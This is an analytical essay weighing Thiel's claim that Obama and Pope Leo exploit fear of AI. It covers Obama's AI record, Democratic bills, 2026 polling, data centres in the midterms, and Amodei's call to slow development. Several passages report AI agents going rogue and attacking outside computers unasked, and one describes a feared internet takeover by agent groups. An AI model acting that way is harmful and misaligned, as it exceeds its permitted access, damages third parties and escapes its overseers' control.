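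The reporter had asked about the industry, so Trump was not necessarily thinking of Obama. Trump gave no reason for his prediction that the dangers would not materialise, and some problems had already occurred. Reuters attributes the alarm partly to cases in which AI agents had gone rogue and hacked outside systems. The warnings therefore had some basis in real events, although those cases don't show that AI will wipe out humanity. Trump's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said that he expected White House meetings on the subject that week.

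### What Obama said about AI from 2016 onwards

Obama's White House published its first report on AI, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, on 12 October 2016. The report is mostly optimistic. The council thought it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years. It described the fear that superintelligent machines might escape human control, and even cause extinction, but concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fear was justified: deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research.

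*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 report from the Obama White House, was cautious about regulation. It advised officials to start from existing rules, and to look for ways to lower the cost of a new rule if it threatened to slow useful inventions. Thiel could have agreed with much of this.

Obama sounded cheerful about technology in a speech in Pittsburgh on 13 October 2016, calling himself "a science geek" and praising researchers for using AI "for the good of all of us" (Obama (2016), in *Remarks at the White House Frontiers Conference at Carnegie Mellon University*). The University of Pittsburgh also quoted him telling the magazine Wired that AI could "generate enormous prosperity and opportunity". But Madanapalle (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence needs to embed human values and relationships*, reports that in the same interview Obama saw a challenge in building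 human values into these systems. According to MIT News, he also complained that American society had become less committed to basic research, and Joi Ito of MIT, who was interviewed with him, said that most of the billion-dollar laboratories now belonged to businesses.

Obama was more worried about jobs. On 20 December 2016, his administration released a second report, on the economy. The White House summarised it in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). Officials expected AI to make the country richer but disrupt the livelihoods of millions of Americans, with drivers and cashiers among the first. They proposed investing in AI, training people for new jobs, and helping workers through the change. In the report itself, the White House called for "aggressive policy action" to help people who lost out.

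In his farewell address in Chicago on 10 January 2017, Obama predicted that the next wave of economic upheaval would come from "the relentless pace of automation", which would make many good middle-class jobs obsolete, as Robotics & Automation News' *Obama warns of divisiveness of automation technology* (2017) reported.

By 2023 Obama was taking the more extreme dangers seriously. He helped President Biden's staff with the executive order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October that year and Trump later revoked. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) quotes aides who say he met industry leaders and pressed them about national security, bias and discrimination. He also discussed regulation with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Worthy News' *Obama Quietly Advised White House On Artificial Intelligence, Aides Say*, which relies on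 NBC News, reports that he warned about biological weapons designed with AI but expected the technology to help with new drugs and cancer research. It also credits him with helping persuade companies to accept voluntary tests of their models before release. Trump's order of June 2026 also relies on voluntary testing.

That November, he told The Verge that there had been "a little bit of naivete" during his presidency about retraining people as programmers. He asked what to tell young people if AI could write code better than all but the best of them (Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs*). In Pittsburgh he had boasted of trying to bring computer science to every student, so he was criticising an idea he had once promoted.

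In a 2025 post on X, Obama shared an article about Amodei and wrote that AI's effects on jobs and the economy were accelerating while people were watching the chaos in Washington, according to Alfapress' *Barack Obama warns*. The Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead*, an undated article that was online before the fundraiser, describes conversations in which he explained his views more fully to young leaders from abroad. He told them that governments had usually helped to start technological revolutions of this size, including the internet, whereas private companies controlled AI. He therefore wanted "some public regulatory structure" to prevent harms such as deepfakes and direct AI towards things people need. He suggested that they concentrate on lost jobs, safeguards for AI agents, and watermarks that distinguish real from fabricated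 content.

Obama's hopes for AI in medicine and his worry about its effect on jobs changed little between 2016 and 2026, and he consistently wanted the government to play a larger role. But his sense of urgency grew. In 2016 his officials thought that fears of superintelligence should hardly affect policy, and in 2026 he was telling his party that AI could be dangerous unless somebody took control of it.

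AI had advanced much faster than the 2016 report anticipated, which is enough to explain why Obama changed his tone, though Thiel could say he did so because the public did. The report's argument that the government should do the same things either way had also become weaker. For instance, a power to stop a company from releasing a model is much easier to justify if the model might help someone kill thousands of people.

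### Whether he was after votes

Some evidence supports Thiel's view. Obama was speaking to donors, and he gave candidates lines to use. His office supplied a partial transcript, so it evidently wanted people to know what he had said, and it presumably chose parts that showed him as it wanted him to appear. He also told the foundation's young leaders that people already sensed that AI might take their jobs and affect how their children learn, and that this was "an opportunity to get ahead of public vague concerns". He meant an opportunity to educate people, but the remark would also fit a campaign strategy.

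Obama was trying to help Democrats win, and some in the party wanted him to do more. The strategist Garry South complained in Washington Examiner's *Obama summoned to action as GOP widens cash advantage* that the times called for a fighter and not an "above-the-fray senior statesman". In October Obama headlined another fundraiser, for Senate Democrats (CBS News' *Obama hosts fundraiser with Senate Democrats* (2026)). Wanting Democrats to win explains why he was at such events, but not why he chose to talk about AI at one of them.

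The earlier record is better evidence of Obama's reasons. In January 2017 AI was hardly an election issue, and he was ten days from leaving office. In 2023 he did much of his work on AI in private, although aides told reporters about it within days of Biden's order. The foundation's young leaders included a woman who teaches people in Mongolia about AI and another who runs a technology company in Portugal. He could win few American votes from them, and he gave them roughly the same message he later gave the donors.

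Obama was also asking candidates to take up a subject on which they could expect well-funded opposition if they attacked AI companies. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who championed the state's law on frontier models, lost a primary for Congress after groups tied to the industry spent millions against him, according to The New Republic.

Obama probably did think that talking about AI would help his party, but a politician has good reason to talk about an issue he believes is both important and popular. Thiel's charge holds only if Obama would not have cared about AI without the political benefit, and Obama's remarks from 2016 and 2017 make that unlikely.

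### What Democrats had proposed by October 2026

Thiel said that Obama "knows the Democrats have no ideas". On AI they had quite a few. Besides the Senate talks in which Amy Klobuchar took part and the House draft to make it easier to sue developers, The New Republic described these proposals in September:

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan, with the Republican Jay Obernolte | Let the government pause the deployment of risky models |
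| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, with Republican support | Make companies report security incidents, and create a way to shut down their most powerful models |
| Ban on superintelligence | Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats | Prohibit AI far more capable than people |
| Plan for workers | Greg Casar | Protect workers from losing their jobs to AI |

Three days after the fundraiser, Jeffries also called for a slowdown, saying on television that Congress should "act urgently" and take decisive action to slow the pace of AI development. He said AI would be a high priority at a meeting of House Democrats that Tuesday (ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026)). He did not say which bill he wanted.

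Democrats did not agree on AI policy. Trahan told Politico that a permanent ban with no chance of passing "doesn't protect anyone", and warned that it could cause a backlash against more sensible rules. The party had been divided since at least January, when Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described a choice between a populist campaign against technology billionaires and a friendlier approach to innovation. Some leading Democrats openly welcomed the industry. In June Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, appeared with Sam Altman at the site of a huge data centre that her staff said would create more than 2,500 union construction jobs. Rashida Tlaib, a Democratic member of Congress from the same state, called the project "disgusting", according to a Fortune (2026) article on Altman's trip to Washington. The party can hardly be using opposition to AI as a substitute for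 a programme when its members disagree this much about it.

The best case for Thiel's remark comes from Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026), published in August, a month before Obama spoke. The article argued that Democrats had offered only one-off proposals, mostly from the party's left, which had won little support among their colleagues. Asked in May what Democrats would do differently on AI if they controlled Congress, Senator Ed Markey replied that they would hold hearings. Another Democratic senator, Mark Warner, said that Congress "desperately" needed the AI community to help it work out what to do.

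This criticism is a little harsh, since Trahan and Lieu had both found Republican partners for their bills and neither bill was a project of the left. But it is fair about the party as a whole. None of the likely presidential candidates for 2028 appears to have published a full plan for AI by October. Obama evidently saw the same gap, since he asked for a clear plan. Thiel was therefore close to the truth if he meant that Democrats had no agreed policy on AI, but that doesn't support his claim that they had turned to AI because they had nothing else to offer.

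Democrats had many ideas on other subjects. The same Axios article calls them "pretty unified" on taxes, health care, antitrust and Iran. When the Republicans met in Dallas in September, Democrats sent members of Congress there to talk about the cost of living and their own agenda, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats prepare counterprogramming blitz for Trump’s midterm convention in Dallas* (2026). In the television interview in which he called for urgent action on AI, Jeffries also explained why Democrats wanted to win the House. He listed the cost of living, petrol, groceries, housing, health care and corruption, but not AI.

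These are mostly goals, and a party can promise cheaper groceries without knowing how to lower prices. A critic could reasonably say that the Democrats had no good ideas. But their main message in September was about prices, and a party using AI to make up for a lack of ideas would probably have focused on AI. Voters then gave them both chambers of Congress, though that alone doesn't show which part of the message worked.

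Thiel has a better case against politicians in general. Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, a left-wing group that monitors corporate influence on government, told The New Republic that people were "scrambling to switch positions on AI" as the industry lost political power. He cited recent reversals by two governors, Democrat Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Republican Greg Abbott of Texas. A governor who had just changed sides would have been a better example than Obama of a politician following public opinion on AI.

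### Critics on the left

Several people who want Democrats to challenge the AI industry thought the party was doing it badly. Five days after the fundraiser, Sargent called its arguments "way too narrow" to convey what was at stake. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy complains that the left talks about AI in abstractions such as "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", which have little emotional meaning for most people. Bracy wants the left to talk more about what these tools do to human life.

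Others objected to the policies, or to the people making them. Hauser thought that Trahan was too willing to give up one protection to get another, and that a narrow focus on safety would leave AI companies free to damage the economy and build more data centres. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, objected to her bill's limits on state laws, which Trahan and Obernolte had narrowed in late July to cover only rules on incident reports and outside audits. Hauser's colleague Henry Burke said that members of House Democrats' AI commission were too close to the big technology companies. All of these critics wanted Democrats to be tougher on the industry, which suggests that the party had not simply decided to oppose AI.

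Rob Flaherty, deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, came closest to the attitude Thiel describes. In a New York Times article summarised in AlterNet's *Democrats ignoring 'biggest political issue' of 2028 race*, he wrote that Democrats should be the party that "channels" people's anger about AI and does something about it. AlterNet reports that he wanted them to "monopolize" the issue so as not to lose voters they take for granted. This was openly an electoral calculation, but Flaherty also argued that AI threatened the jobs of urban professionals, an important part of the party's support. Parties are supposed to defend the people who vote for them, so a threat to those people's jobs is a legitimate reason to take up an issue. Flaherty's advice implies that Democrats had not yet made AI their issue.

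In mid-November, after the election, a Democratic group began a new effort to find ways to address voters' concerns about AI before the 2028 presidential race, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

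## Polls and elections: whether criticising AI wins support

Thiel's accusation depends on AI being politically unpopular, and polls largely support this. Most Americans, including many Republicans, are wary of AI. But in 2026 voters cared more about prices than about AI, and the elections provide little evidence that criticising AI wins many votes.

### How unpopular AI is

Two national pollsters asked about AI in the days around Thiel's first Nashville lecture. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial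 intelligence is developing too fast*).

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story. Of those adults, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good, according to the university's own account, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

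Quinnipiac also found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, so someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand might still be somewhat concerned. The 38%, which is still high, is a better estimate of how many people are seriously alarmed.

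*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys to see how much the wording of questions matters. It uses only surveys from pollsters who select people at random, because polls of volunteers can be badly wrong. In one volunteer poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% agreed when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question.

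Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. The gap varied, partly because many people choose a middle answer when they can. Pew Research Center (2026) let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* covers views of the country's next ten years rather than of people's own daily lives. The table compares these two surveys with the September polls.

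| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Topic | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast | 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 | Effect on daily life | 53% more harm | 34% more good |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned | 9% more excited |
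| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Effect on the US over ten years | 42% negative | 17% positive |

People with strong opinions about AI mostly view it negatively. Roser notes that in an October Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Most of this hostility was already there in 2023. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. If Obama was attracted by AI's unpopularity, he could have made his public appeal to Democrats three years earlier. Thiel could reply that politicians are slow to notice changes in public opinion, or that people now feel more strongly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are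 rising quickly* (2026) gives the second reply some support, since its headline describes a recent increase in concern.

People who dislike AI do not necessarily want to get rid of it. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of American companies' AI work, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about half said the same of promoting innovation.

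Some people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among those who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% agreed, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*.

The popular position is therefore to regulate AI and slow it down, which is close to what Leo asks for. Obama's request for a plan also fits it. Simply opposing AI, as Thiel says Obama wants Democrats to do, would go further than most voters do.

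Many people also share Thiel's worry about China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China. As Bloomberg points out, it is unclear how the same people would rank that against safety.

### Democrats and Republicans

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but the size of the difference depends on the question. In June, Pew found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In a YouGov poll that month, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

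Many Republicans, then, share the general unease about AI but are not greatly alarmed. A Republican who criticises AI would please many people in the party, which helps to explain why several Republicans in Congress were working on AI rules. This support may not last, because Trump and the leading Democrats were beginning to take opposite sides on AI. On climate change, the parties' voters moved far apart after their leaders did the same.

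Voters had not clearly credited either party for its position on AI. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither could do a good job. Other pollsters found a Democratic lead. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* calls it a significant advantage. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 42% of registered voters preferred the Democrats on AI and 29% the Republicans.

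The form of the question probably explains much of this disagreement. Quinnipiac counted people as seeing no difference between the parties only if they volunteered that answer, and 13% did. Many of those who told AP-NORC they trusted neither party would presumably have named one if pressed.

Many voters in Quinnipiac's poll probably preferred the Democrats on AI because they preferred the party in general. The Democrats led by 13 points on AI, and the same voters preferred a Democratic House to a Republican one by 12 points, 51% to 39%. Trump's poor rating on AI probably also reflects his general unpopularity. In AP-NORC's poll, 31% approved of his handling of AI and 67% disapproved, while in Quinnipiac's, 34% of voters approved of his presidency as a whole and 61% disapproved.

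### Where AI ranked among voters' priorities

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters when they choose a candidate, whichever side of it they take. When salience is low, even a very popular position gains a candidate few votes.

Suppose 1,000 voters match AP-NORC's result, so that 640 think AI is developing too fast and 80 think it is developing too slowly. If a candidate promises to slow it down and 2% of each group change their vote because of this, the candidate gains about 13 votes and loses about 2. That gain is small, even though eight times as many voters like the position as dislike it. If the 80 feel more strongly and 20% of them change their vote, the candidate loses 16 votes and ends up slightly worse off. The percentages who switch are invented, but they show why a politician cannot decide whether to campaign on AI from a poll about AI alone.

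In the autumn of 2026, voters ranked other issues above AI. Pew's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported on 8 October that the economy was the top issue for voters of both parties. Three weeks later, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, health care and the Iran war as the leading priorities in Gallup's polling. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

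The largest survey accompanied the election and covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). PBS News reported that about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 30% for all other issues, including health care, immigration, the war and AI, so AI can have been the top issue for only a small minority.

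An issue can still affect a vote without ranking first. Voters who see little difference between two candidates on prices might choose between them on AI. And someone who worries about losing a job to AI may well tell a pollster that the economy is the main issue. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his biggest concern about AI was job losses, including his own. The rankings therefore probably understate AI's importance somewhat, though it is hard to guess by how much.

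### Asking voters about candidates

In a Quinnipiac poll released on 29 September, 71% of voters said they preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI. This supports Thiel's view that attacking AI is good politics, but less strongly than it seems to, because voters could say so without giving up a candidate they liked on taxes or abortion, or voting for the other party.

A survey experiment can get closer to a real choice. Researchers randomly assign a large number of people to read one of two descriptions of a candidate, which differ only in the candidate's position on AI. In one, the candidate wants strict safety rules, and in the other, the candidate wants to leave AI companies alone. Because the assignment is random, any substantial difference in support must come from the position. The descriptions should also include the candidate's party, since most people vote for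 their usual party whatever they think of AI. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about 4 points, so researchers could detect a large effect but might miss a small one that could still decide a close race.

The timing of two polls provided a rougher test. In a Quinnipiac poll released on 10 September, the day Obama spoke privately to donors, voters preferred a Democratic House by 49% to 38%. Over the next few days his remarks became public, and Amodei and Jeffries both called for a slowdown. In the poll released on 29 September, the Democratic lead was 12 points, compared with 11 in the earlier poll.

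A one-point change is within the margin of error of a typical poll. Other news could have hidden an effect, and Republicans were criticising AI too. Still, if prominent Democrats could quickly win many votes by talking about AI, their party's lead would probably have grown by more than a point during one of the busiest fortnights ever for the subject.

### Data centres in the campaign

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, became a major campaign issue. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% opposed having a new one in their community, up from 65% in March. By August, candidates in both parties were increasingly running advertisements against them, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Levy (2026) wrote in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* that the opposition had disrupted the plans of some of the world's richest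 companies and led Trump to defend the industry. Desjardins and Anderson's television report, *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, presented data centres as a rare subject that united voters.

Opposition still differed by party. In a Politico poll, 53% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump's voters (Washington Examiner, *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*). Both shares are well below Quinnipiac's 72%, so the wording of the question probably matters a good deal here too.

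People can also oppose a data centre for reasons that have little to do with AI. Brookings lists electricity rates, water use and doubts about job creation. Researchers at Harvard's Salata Institute compared several possible reasons and found that the expected effect on the community's quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other they measured. The apparent effect of electricity prices fell by about half once they accounted for the other reasons.

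Someone who objects to a noisy data centre near home might object to a warehouse for the same reason. Obama spoke to the donors mainly about safety, jobs and children, and Leo has focused on weapons, inequality and the power of a few companies. Anger about data centres may have made voters more willing to listen to either man, but a candidate's gains from opposing a local data centre do not show that a papal letter on AI would be popular.

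Three primary contests show how mixed the results were:

- **Kansas.** Cindy Holscher won the Democratic nomination for governor against Ethan Corson, who had taken a centrist position on data centres. But Republicans nominated Ty Masterson, whose position was similar to Corson's, despite attacks on him over tax incentives for data centres. Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* describes both results.
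- **Festus, Missouri.** In this city of 12,000, residents were fighting a $6 billion data centre. A Republican candidate for county office had criticised communication about the project and beat several rivals who had said nothing on the record about it. No Democrat was running.
- **New York.** Alex Bores, the state legislator opposed by groups tied to the AI industry, lost his primary for Congress.

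The Festus race is the clearest success for a critic, but it was a local contest over a local building. In Kansas, the same centrist position lost in one party and won in the other. Bores is the only one of these candidates whose main cause was the safety of AI models. He lost, but the money spent against him makes it hard to tell what voters thought of that cause. Journalists also choose races like these because AI or data centres featured in them, so these races are not a fair sample of the whole election.

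Political spending made criticising AI riskier for candidates. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from investors and technology executives. Critics running for office could also expect some help, because Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want safeguards on AI. Obama and Leo were not running for office, so they could take a popular position without facing that risk. This makes Thiel's suspicion of them a little more reasonable than suspicion of a candidate like Bores would be.

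### What the November elections can show

The best national evidence on how voters felt about data centres comes from the exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed having one in their community.

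CBS News concludes that opposition to data centres helped the Democrats, because most voters who opposed them backed Democratic candidates. That majority does not show that the issue won the party any votes. If 54% of all voters chose a Democrat and data centres changed no one's vote, about 54% of opponents would still have voted Democratic, because opponents made up most of the electorate. To show an effect, pollsters would need to find that opponents voted Democratic more often than otherwise similar people who did not mind data centres.

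CBS News also reports that most Republicans opposed a local data centre and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Some may have had a Republican candidate who agreed with them. But on the whole, this is a sign that even the AI issue people felt most strongly about mattered little to how they voted.

The Democrats had many other advantages. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War, and Trump was unpopular. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by him. About four in ten said they had voted to oppose him, and roughly half said the cost of living and government corruption were crucial to their choice, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026). *What motivated voters in the 2026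 midterm elections* (Sanders, Lodhi and Yoo, 2026) reported that Republicans had hoped to keep the voters who elected Trump in 2024, but young people were less likely to support them than they had been to support him.

Because so many causes worked in the same direction, the national result cannot show how much any one of them contributed. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar districts. If Democrats who campaigned against AI and Democrats who ignored it both gained five points on their party's 2024 result, the issue added nothing. If the first group gained eight points instead, AI would be a plausible explanation for the extra three, provided those candidates were not also stronger in other ways.

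Politicians may still believe that AI won votes. That belief matters for the popularity charge because people act on what they expect. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, saw "real potential rewards to either party" that could convince the public it had the right approach. Obama could have read the polls the same way in September. But to earn the reward Levendusky describes, a politician would need to offer a convincing policy, not just complain about AI.

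### Whether Obama or Leo became more popular

In Gallup polls in 2025, before Thiel accused them, a little under 60% of Americans had a favourable opinion of Pope Leo, and about the same share had one of Obama. They therefore needed a popular cause less than most politicians do, though they could still have wanted more support.

Comparing each man's rating shortly before and shortly after his main statement on AI would help test whether it affected his support, but ordinary polls would detect only a large change. AP-NORC's September poll had a margin of error of 2.9 points. If the centre repeated the poll many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 2.9 points of the figure it would get by interviewing every adult. Its earlier poll of 1,165 adults, taken from 23 to 27 July, before Obama's fundraiser, had a smaller sample, which implies a margin of about 3.9 points.

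Imagine that both polls had included a question about Obama and that his favourable rating had risen from 59% to 62%. The margin of error for the change combines the margins of the two polls:

√(2.9² + 3.9²) ≈ 4.9 points

The hypothetical 3-point rise is smaller than that margin of error, so it could easily be chance. By the same method, opposition to local data centres probably did rise between Quinnipiac's two polls, because the increase from 65% to 72% is larger than the margin of error for that change, which is a little under 5 points.

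Obama's remarks are unlikely to have raised his rating by as much as 5 points. Even on the generous assumption that a third of Americans heard about his speech to donors and one in ten of them came to like him as a result, his rating would rise by only about 3 points. Pollsters would need about 4,000 people in each survey to distinguish a 3-point rise from chance, and they would still miss a real one about half the time.

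Leo's rating would be even harder to interpret. He published *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026, a month after his public quarrel with Trump over the Iran war and two weeks before his speech on abuse in Spain. Any of these could have changed Americans' opinion of him. Most Catholics also live outside the United States, so American polls would miss most of the people whose approval a pope might want.

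Leo tends to lose support among Trump's Catholic voters when he contradicts Trump. But 54% of Republicans say AI is developing too fast, so he probably lost less support by disagreeing with Trump about AI than by disagreeing with him about the war or migrants. That makes AI a fairly safe subject for a pope in the United States, whether he wants to be liked there or is simply worried about AI.

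## Whether people who build AI share the fears

People who accuse someone of exploiting a fear usually imply that the fear is false or exaggerated. A politician can also exploit a well-founded fear, but then he is telling people something true. The views of the people who build AI therefore matter. They know the technology well, and most have a financial reason to play down its dangers, since alarm invites regulation and lawsuits. Some critics say AI companies gain from the alarm, and if that is true, the builders' warnings are weaker evidence.

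### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the week of Obama's fundraiser, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He thought OpenAI's staff did not really understand what was at stake. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

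Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger leads its research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

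Both men work on safety, and people who choose that work are probably more worried than their colleagues. But in July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow the automated development of AI. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes "fear and dread bordering on panic" at an outwardly friendly October conference in Berkeley, though the guests included safety activists as well as company executives.

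In an older survey, from 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer was 5%. When the question covered only disasters caused by people losing control of AI, the typical answer was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so they are better read as a sign of unease than as careful estimates. Still, the researchers gave them before ChatGPT came out, when fear of AI was very unlikely to help anyone win an election.

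### Amodei's plan to slow down

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

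He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees so that they could check the companies' safety claims. Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Companies would keep training new models throughout.

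Leo had asked for much the same four months earlier, when he called for governments to slow AI down and for stronger international oversight. Amodei also warns of serious economic disruption, which has worried Obama since 2016. But Amodei worries more than either man about losing control of AI, and says less than Leo about inequality and weapons. The fears of people who build AI therefore support only part of what the pope and Obama have said.

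Amodei had not always wanted to slow down. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. In January 2026 he was still criticising "doomerism" for exaggerated language that reminded him of religion or science fiction, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, although he also thought real danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

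Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Gupta (2026), in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*, quotes Altman as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Tuddenham observes that Thiel's opposition to regulation increasingly sets him apart from the people building the technology.

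But agreeing in a social media post doesn't commit anyone to act. On 28 August, two weeks before Altman's post, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one. Altman could still be sincere, because a chief executive can want every company to slow down but refuse to be the first.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic did eventually go first, in a small way, when Amodei announced on 30 November that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. *Anthropic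 delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and related projects.

The delay will probably make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate of two to three days for how much later it will arrive. Lifland thinks this estimate from the forecasting group is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

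Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Lifland's group expects this to have a larger effect. If the rule stayed in force as AI advanced, the group estimates, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

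Other people who fear AI thought Amodei's offer was far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the offer is like slowing to 85. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Thiel's accusation about China rests on the same worry, but Amodei also wants the United States to seek agreements with China on AI safety.

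Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since a delay can erase much of one company's lead and still hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous model. That makes the delay better evidence of Amodei's sincerity than of any gain in safety. But investors do not seem to have minded. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

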